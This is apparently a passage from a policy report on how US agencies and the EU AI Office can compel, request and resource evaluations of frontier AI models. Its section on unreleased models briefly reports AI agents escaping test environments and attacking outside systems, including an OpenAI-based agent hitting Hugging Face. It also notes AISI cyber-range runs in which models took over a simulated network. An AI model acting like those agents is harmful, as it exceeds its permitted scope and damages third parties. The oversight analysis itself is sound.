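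The procedure was informal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. The government later refused to release emails about trusted partners, the earliest of which dates from 25 June, the day before the launch. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) relays a report that the White House cleared the general release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. The company set that release for 9 July.

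No statute or order required OpenAI to wait. The company described its cooperation as voluntary, and in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* it called the limited launch the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI had a recent example of what might happen if it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official's account that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause its release before resorting to the order. It is not publicly known whether officials threatened OpenAI with a similar order, and they may not have needed to. The government got a two-week delay and a say over the first customers without having to defend any legal theory.

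Officials can make a request like this quickly and tailor it to the model, but it doesn't establish a process for later releases. OpenAI had no published criteria to prepare for, and a smaller company might not get White House meetings to learn what officials wanted. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which the agencies finished a few weeks later, was supposed to provide a repeatable process, but the government has kept its contents secret.

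### The Defense Production Act

The US government has used a compulsory power over frontier developers as a group only once. In October 2023, President Biden's main executive order on AI invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order covered any company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

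Commerce relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the government collect information from companies and makes wilful refusal a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. Every developer that used more than a set amount of computing in training had to file the same report, whether or not officials suspected it of wrongdoing. This made the power better suited to regular oversight than export controls are.

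Biden's order required companies only to report information, not to let officials test their models. Section 705 does allow officials to inspect a company's premises and property, and a future president might argue that a model counts as property, though Biden did not try this. Using section 705 to require certification would be harder still, because it lets officials gather facts but not approve products.

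In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The new administration, according to Roytburg and Nolan, called the reporting requirement overly burdensome, but seventeen months later it was approving OpenAI's customers by name.

### Government purchasing

A government can also put conditions on what it buys. It does not need to suspect wrongdoing, and it can ask for almost anything a seller will accept, including tests before delivery, access for its own evaluators, and certificates. Companies must already hold a cybersecurity certificate from an accredited outside assessor to win some Pentagon contracts. A similar condition for AI models would be the easiest kind of certification for the US to introduce, because agencies could write it into their contracts.

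Such a condition would not bind a company that can do without federal contracts. Even a company that wants them could certify a government version and sell a different one to everyone else, so the test might not cover the model the public uses.

In February 2026, the Pentagon went well beyond ordinary contract terms by designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Thomas and colleagues explain that this barred contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the US military. A company with this designation can also lose customers outside the government, because a defence contractor may not want to maintain separate AI systems for military and other work.

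The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, not because a model failed a test. Laws on supply-chain risk deal mainly with sabotage and spying by adversaries, and Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious". In June, Anthropic and the government were still fighting over it in federal courts in Washington and California, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

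A developer could reasonably conclude from this case that displeasing the Pentagon is dangerous, but it would learn nothing about how safe its models have to be. It might even hesitate to keep restrictions it considers necessary for safety. If officials used the same designation to punish companies that declined testing, they would need to show that an untested model threatens the supply chain in the sense Congress intended.

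### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

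These demands are compulsory. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw one, but if it still refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Investigators can obtain a company's unpublished internal test results, including results that contradict its advertising. They would struggle to use a subpoena to make the company run a new test, because subpoenas are for collecting existing evidence and questioning people about it.

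Consumer protection law also depends on a company's claims or on harm to consumers. If a developer advertised that its chatbot was safe for children while its own tests found otherwise, the FTC would have a strong case. It would have less basis for a case against a developer that promised very little. The agency can also act against an "unfair" practice that involves no false claim, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, which is difficult for a catastrophe that has not happened.

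The FTC could come closest to requiring regular evaluation by settling a case. Its settlements over privacy and data security have often required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years, as Facebook's did in 2012. A settlement with an AI developer could require the same for its safeguards. The developer would face financial penalties for violating this requirement, which would outlast several generations of models. But the settlement would bind only that developer, and the FTC would first have to build a case against it.

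### Licensing without published rules

Some observers think these powers have already made "voluntary" testing compulsory. Transformer concluded from the Anthropic order that a company now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. Semafor saw the beginnings of a new regulatory regime. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

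The events of June give this view considerable support. Anthropic lost the use of its best models after declining a request, while OpenAI accepted one and got its general release in two weeks. Any developer that watched both cases would think hard before refusing to let CAISI test a model.

But the two cases show only that refusing the government is risky, not that every frontier model must pass a test. Officials acted against Anthropic after another company reported a problem to them. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A licensing system would have to treat those models alike or explain why it treated them differently.

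Certification also needs things that a private letter does not provide, including a standard. Anthropic complained that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a safeguard failure is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It has started to draft a scale for measuring severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Without one, Anthropic could not learn from the 12 June letter how strong its safeguards had to be, and other developers could not tell from the case what to fix in their own models.

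The order also took effect immediately, without notice, and customers who had done nothing wrong lost a product they had paid for. They had little chance to appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, and Legion's case ended before a judge ruled on any such argument. The companies that officials left off the list for GPT-5.6 had even less basis for a challenge, since Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that the system had neither published criteria nor an appeal process.

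Defenders of the order can answer that procedure takes time, during which a dangerous model can do harm. Semafor reported that on 26 June, with Fable still blocked, a Commerce spokesperson pointed to how quickly the government had acted on its concerns about Anthropic. The need for speed is a fair argument for having an emergency power, which most licensing systems include, but a weaker argument for running the whole system that way. Just Security suggests that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may be left for now with private orders to one company at a time.

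Anthropic itself wants a more formal process. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds it unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, who called the letter "standardless", thinks Congress should write the standards and the process.

Commerce could provide some of this under existing law. The Mondaq analysis suggests that it identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on models with those features, so that every developer knows which models are covered. So far Commerce has done the opposite, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models, which the administration had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains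 that the rule's new restrictions apply to advanced chips, including those bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Those restrictions are public, but developers still have only the letters to Anthropic as a guide to when a model will need a licence.

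## The EU AI Office's powers to evaluate models and how it has used them

Unlike the American export-control letters, the EU's AI Act sets out the European Commission's powers over developers in advance. The Commission can start by asking questions and go as far as fining the developer or removing its model from the market. By early December 2026, four months after these powers took effect, the AI Office had publicly used only the power to ask for information.

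### Which companies the rules cover

*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) criticises the Act for defining general-purpose models as a fixed legal category when the technology keeps changing. The definition requires "significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines rely mainly on the computing power used in training. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher.

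Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there, so the Commission has someone to contact.

Articles 51 and 52 let the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. This is useful because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The Commission also expects providers to notify it while they are still developing a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office should learn about the model before customers do.

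Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

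According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Leading developers replace their models so often that this extra time applies to few of the most capable ones.

### Requests for information

The AI Office can learn about possible breaches from outsiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a complaints channel for businesses that build on another company's model, and a secure inbox where people who work with a provider can report violations anonymously. An engineer who knew that a company had left bad test results out of its documentation could report the omission through the inbox.

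Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and list the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

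Under Article 91, the Commission may also request information from a provider on behalf of the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel must explain why it needs the information for its work.

### Ordering an evaluation

The Commission needs a stronger reason to test a model than to request information about it. To check compliance, it must first request information under Article 91. Suppose a provider reports that its model gives hackers little help, but does not describe how it tested this. The Commission would first have to ask for the test records. If the reply did not settle whether the provider was complying, the Commission could test the model.

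Article 92 does not require the Commission to request documents before evaluating a model to investigate systemic risks.

That alarm may come from the Scientific Panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Article 92 mentions such an alert as a particular reason to investigate, but the Office can act without one, and it doesn't have to evaluate the model when it receives one.

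The procedure comes partly from Article 92 and partly from the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, which took effect on 10 August, about a week after the powers themselves:

1. The AI Office consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Board gives its view but has no veto.
2. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. It can skip this step.
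3. The Commission adopts a formal decision requesting access. The decision gives the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing, and specifies which parts of the model the provider must open up and by what technical means.
4. The provider gives access, and the Office's own staff or outside experts test the model.

The European Commission can request the same access that the provider's own employees have, as well as access to the computers that run the model. It can also have evaluators inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, which customers normally cannot do. Its decision requesting access may set a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider could not comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. But the access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If API access would be enough, a company could reasonably argue against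 handing over its weights.

Finding independent experts could be difficult. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. The four organisations that OpenAI named in November, for example, all have agreements with OpenAI. The rules do not automatically exclude such organisations, but the Commission would have to explain why it considered them independent. A provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot block the appointment.

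Article 92 does not establish a pre-release review, so a developer that has heard nothing from the AI Office can launch a model in the EU without waiting. Some reports overstate the law, including The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, which describes a power to demand evaluations before release.

### Changing or withdrawing a model

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, if it is not satisfied, request that a provider comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider of a closed model could withdraw it by cutting off European customers, but if the weights were public, people who had downloaded them would still have their copies.

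The compliance clause leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must rely on the mitigation clause, which applies only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore needs to be able to test models well to demand safer ones. It could still fine a company for breaching Article 55 without evaluating the model.

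The clause on withdrawing a model does not mention an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could have a model withdrawn without testing it, but would have to test the model before requesting a milder safeguard against systemic risk. The Commission would probably struggle to defend withdrawing a model without testing it in court, because every measure has to be "necessary and appropriate" and test results would be the obvious evidence of that.

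Many cases may instead end in a settlement. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle an investigation without a formal finding against them. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitment.

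Providers also have procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes the recital that gives them the protections in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Article 18 requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and to give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act, unless the matter is too urgent.

The July rules use the same idea of urgency to let the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure. A company might challenge the power itself. The Commission adopted the rules under two provisions of the Act, which authorise it to set out how evaluations work and to create procedural safeguards for cases about fines. On its face, an order to keep a model off the market falls under neither provision. The Commission could answer that it needs interim measures to make its other powers effective.

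### The size of the fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million.

A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was just over $400 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $12 billion.

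The same maximum fine applies whether a company breaks the Act's substantive rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but the official text of Article 101 contains no lower tier. A lower fine for refusing access would weaken compulsory testing, because a company that expected a bad result could save money by keeping evaluators out. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, has told companies that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", The Next Web reports.

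The Commission is unlikely to start with the maximum fine. It can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. Before deciding, it sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then see the Commission's file, although only its outside lawyers and experts may see confidential documents from other firms. If the company appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

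A company cannot expect to avoid a fine just by delaying. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the time limits in the July rules. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from when it ends. Each new request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, and the period pauses while a case is in court.

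A more serious weakness is that the fine may be a single payment. Article 101 grants the power to impose fines, but it mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, only in a sentence about how to calculate the amount. A very rich company might decide to pay the fine and still keep evaluators out. The Commission could respond with a new request and another fine, or it could restrict the model.

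### The first requests

In its published answers about the new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice. In these informal exchanges, providers explain how they assess and reduce risks, and the AI Office asks them to improve. The Office had held the dialogues for a year before August and said that it would, if anything, hold more, and that it would use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

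Companies sometimes volunteer information to the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their models' intrusions into outside systems before telling the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post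 by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, who wrote about enforcement there on the last weekend of August, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

One set of questions concerned safety and security, including how providers protect their models, arrange independent outside evaluations and monitor the models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the companies asked the second set had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. That fits the Commission's description of formal requests as a step to take when talking has not worked.

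TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen said in October that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and the copyright questions to about 20. The total roughly matches the "more than 30" companies that the spokesman mentioned in August. Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 to the copyright group alone, which appears to conflict with Virkkunen's figure of about 20.

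The Commission's requests came with guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that assessing them takes great expertise and enough time. A company that hires an evaluator for a few days before a launch could now find it harder to persuade the Commission that the evaluation was adequate.

### Whether companies must answer

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". EU law often distinguishes between a simple request and a request by formal decision. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, Mondaq explains that a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined if its answer is incorrect or misleading. With a formal decision, the Commission can make the company answer and also punish an incomplete reply.

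Article 91, which applies to general-purpose models, makes no such distinction. The provider has to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The more natural reading is that a model provider must answer even a "simple" request. But a company that wanted to resist could argue that, by calling the request "simple", the Commission had used the name of a voluntary procedure. The Commission could remove the doubt by adopting a formal decision, which the company could then challenge in court. Access to a model always requires a formal decision.

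On 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies had also received requests, which it describes as binding. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing that report, says the Commission had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, the same topics as in August, so it is not clear whether the two companies received new letters in October. It is also not public whether the Commission used simple requests or formal decisions.

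Under the July rules, the Commission can request information before it opens formal proceedings, and it can decide after reading the answers not to open any. Some headlines nevertheless called this step an investigation. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx. By early December, no Article 92 evaluation, corrective measure or fine had become public. As far as the public record shows, the Commission is still collecting answers, though it might have begun an evaluation confidentially.

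Providers' answers may already be useful. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the rules had forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Outsiders therefore have the same difficulty judging the Commission's requests as judging CAISI's tests.

Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. When its powers over very large online platforms began in 2023, it opened formal proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph points out that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. The platforms still took notice because they could see the Commission building cases against them. The Commission has not yet opened a similar public case against an AI developer.

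Campaigners want the AI Office to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk nonprofit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. There is also political pressure against moving faster. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers that the AI Office might fine are American.

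### When American law blocks access

Before August, the EU had trouble getting access to an American model, Anthropic's Mythos. It sought access for months before the company agreed in June to share the model, according to The Next Web. American export controls then delayed the testing. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen said in June that access to models would "become mandatory" where necessary once the new powers began.

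The US licence requirement for Mythos in June would have applied to the AI Office even if the Commission had been able to demand the model then. Anthropic could have obeyed such a demand only by violating the US order. If it had refused, it could have argued that the refusal was not its fault. The Commission could have replied that a company that can't show a model to the regulator shouldn't sell it in Europe.

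The Commission's strongest threat, keeping a model off the European market, also loses much of its force when an American order has already cut off foreign access. An EU official conceded to AFP that the problem could arise again. Unless the two governments agree to exempt regulators, the US government can refuse a licence and so prevent the AI Office from examining an American model.

### Models that have not been released

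Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that has not yet reached the market. The summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic raise this question because they happened while models were being tested. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic found three incidents of its own by checking more than 140,000 test runs.

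Several provisions suggest that it doesn't:

- Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI *systems*, it also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. It does not mention this for models.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.
- Article 3(63) makes a similar exception in its definition of a general-purpose model.
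- Recital 97, which helps to interpret the Act, indicates that providers' duties should begin once the model is on the market.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, read the law this way and see the result as a gap. They told AFP that Europeans are "unprotected" during the testing phase, partly because the EU has shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm.

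The Commission disagrees. One of its officials told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Regnier made a similar argument to AFP and counted cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse among those effects.

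This position has practical appeal, since it would be strange if a company had to control a model it sells to the public but had no duty under the Act to control a more capable one in its laboratory. But the provisions listed above depend on whether a company has released a model, not on whether the model has caused harm. A developer whose model escapes by accident has not offered it to anyone, even though the model has affected the outside world.

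The exclusion for testing in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission may argue that an agent on the open internet was being tested in such conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems, and neither company meant its test to reach an outside organisation. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would need to show that the provider had placed the model on the market under Article 2(1)(a).

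The case is stronger for covering models that a company uses in its own business. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out two ways the Act could cover them. The first concerns a developer that builds an unreleased model into an AI system for its own staff. Recital 97 treats a model as on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as they do not affect people's rights. A developer could rely on that exception for an internal research assistant, but less easily if the assistant helped run its commercial service.

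The paper also argues that "placing on the market" could include making a model available for any business use in the EU, including the provider's own. This is a broad reading, since the phrase normally refers to supplying something to someone else. It also requires use in the EU, so it might not cover a model that engineers use only in California.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes the related argument that the exclusion in Article 2(8) protects the research that comes before internal deployment, and ends when a company starts to use the system for its ordinary work. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. These arguments may apply to a model that writes a company's code every day, but they are much weaker for a model in a one-off safety test.

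Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. A model already on sale remains subject to the Act while its developer runs new tests on it. If a similar agent ran only on an unreleased model, the developer would have a better argument for not reporting the incident.

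The Commission can still do a lot without winning this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe and have duties for those models. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for any information it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and a failure to contain one model in a test may be evidence of how the company secures the others. The Commission would find it harder to justify demanding access to the unreleased model, and harder still to fine a company for what that model did. A company facing a fine over the July incidents could also argue that the Commission had no power to impose fines until August.

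The Commission can also cite the notification duty. If a provider must report a systemic-risk model while still developing it, at least some of the Act's rules apply before release. A company could answer that lawmakers deliberately made this the only duty that applies before a model reaches the market. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively, and it probably cannot do so until a company contests a decision or a fine.

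## Staff, money and technical access at the two offices

The AI Office would need people to test models even if the courts accepted the Commission's reading of the AI Act. Its unit for the most advanced models has about 40 staff. CAISI probably has fewer technical staff, and it has had no permanent director since July. On plausible assumptions, each office could fully evaluate about 15 to 20 models a year, while the leading developers together may release 30 or more.

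### CAISI's budget

Published figures for CAISI's funding seem to conflict. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026 and almost six times as much for AISI.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. CAISI has also borrowed $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems, which brings its 2026 budget to $15 million. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of the UK's AISI at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. That is just under six times CAISI's budget with the loan and between eight and nine times its budget without it. The $10 million figure is the better guide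 to what CAISI can afford in the long run, because it can't hire permanent staff on a two-year loan. Bills in Congress would raise CAISI's budget, but none had become law by early December.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Mint counts more than 100 technical staff at AISI, so CAISI would have about 30 if the same ratio holds for technical staff. CAISI's technical staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on getting models to behave as intended.

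CAISI can also borrow experts. It chairs a task force that brings in experts from partner agencies, according to slides from NIST (2026), and it has research agreements with outside groups such as METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. CAISI's staff count therefore understates the expertise available for a test, although the borrowed experts have other jobs.

### CAISI's leadership and publications

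In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI while still running the rest of the institute. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that he still held both jobs.

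CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June, shortly after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop while agencies implemented the order. Some officials saw this as Cairncross and his allies trying to gain more say over model evaluation. CAISI kept testing models internally. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but publication had not resumed by the time of the Associated Press report in November. NIST still issues CAISI's guidance on testing methods, such as the draft on measuring uplift, so the halt seems to apply mainly to findings about particular models.

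Under the plan reported in October, three senior CAISI officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA adds that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement of informal reporting, so it is unclear how much of the plan has gone ahead.

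If CAISI ever ran compulsory evaluations, a developer that failed one would want to know that the White House had not influenced the result. CAISI would find that harder to show if its senior staff reported to an official who had told them to stop publishing.

CAISI's findings also seem to have had little effect on this year's biggest decisions. It apparently tested Anthropic's Fable and Mythos days before the government forced them offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that were not listed, because it shares its results with developers in confidence and the companies decide what to publish.

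### The AI Office's staff and facilities

The AI Office had 100 staff in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of that year, according to Euronews (2025). By July 2026 it had 145 in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety unit, which handles the most advanced models, had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance unit had 34. The rest, about half the staff, do other work, such as promoting AI in European industry.

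Other counts of the safety unit's staff range from Stan's 36 to the "over 40" that Commission vice-president Virkkunen gave the European Parliament, probably because they were made on different dates or in different ways. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people in September and found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

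More staff should arrive in 2027. The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts for the new enforcement work, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units will share about 40 new positions, so the safety unit might gain about 20.

The EU AI Office has been slow to hire, even for its top jobs. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the Office's director also ran the unit. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the post had gone to Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Applications for chief scientific adviser closed in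 December 2024, and Politis reported around the start of August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed.

Pay is part of the EU AI Office's hiring problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million. AISI also pays less than the companies, but Mint reports that many of its staff, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took a pay cut to join. So a government can recruit good evaluators without matching the companies' salaries if the work is attractive enough.

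The AI Office still seems to lack a secure place to test the most dangerous models. In September 2026 the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to the German trade publication etailment. It declined to give details and has not announced since then that any have opened. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it received, a spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

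The table compares the two offices with AISI, which has no regulatory powers of its own and also depends on developers' consent.

| | CAISI | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual budget** | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Paid from the Commission's budget; a further €9.08 million tender, spread over several years, pays for outside evaluators | About £66 million |
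| **Technical staff** | Probably about 30 | About 40 in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | More than 100 |
| **Evaluations completed** | More than 40 by May 2026 | None announced | No comparable total |
| **Access to closed models** | By agreement with five developers, often with safeguards reduced | Can demand access since August 2026, but has not publicly done so | By agreement, including early access to Mythos |
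| **Findings published** | Model assessments halted in June 2026 | None | Yes, most recently in December 2026 |

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers but the least testing experience. By May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model. The AI Office's compulsory powers had not yet taken effect, but AISI had already tested Mythos without having any such powers. Developers have a reason to give AISI access because it often finds flaws that they can then fix. Legal powers can get the AI Office the same access, but it will need comparable skills to make good use of it.

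### What an evaluation costs

An evaluation requires computing, skilled people, a secure place to work and access to the model. Computing can be cheap. In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest cyber range, which is a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, and the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

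At that price, a week's pay for one of the AI Office's best-paid recruits would cover more than a dozen runs. A thousand runs would cost $168,000, about 1 percent of CAISI's funding for 2026. Computing would become a significant expense if CAISI did a thousand runs for every major model. At 30 models a year, it would cost about $5 million, or a third of that funding.

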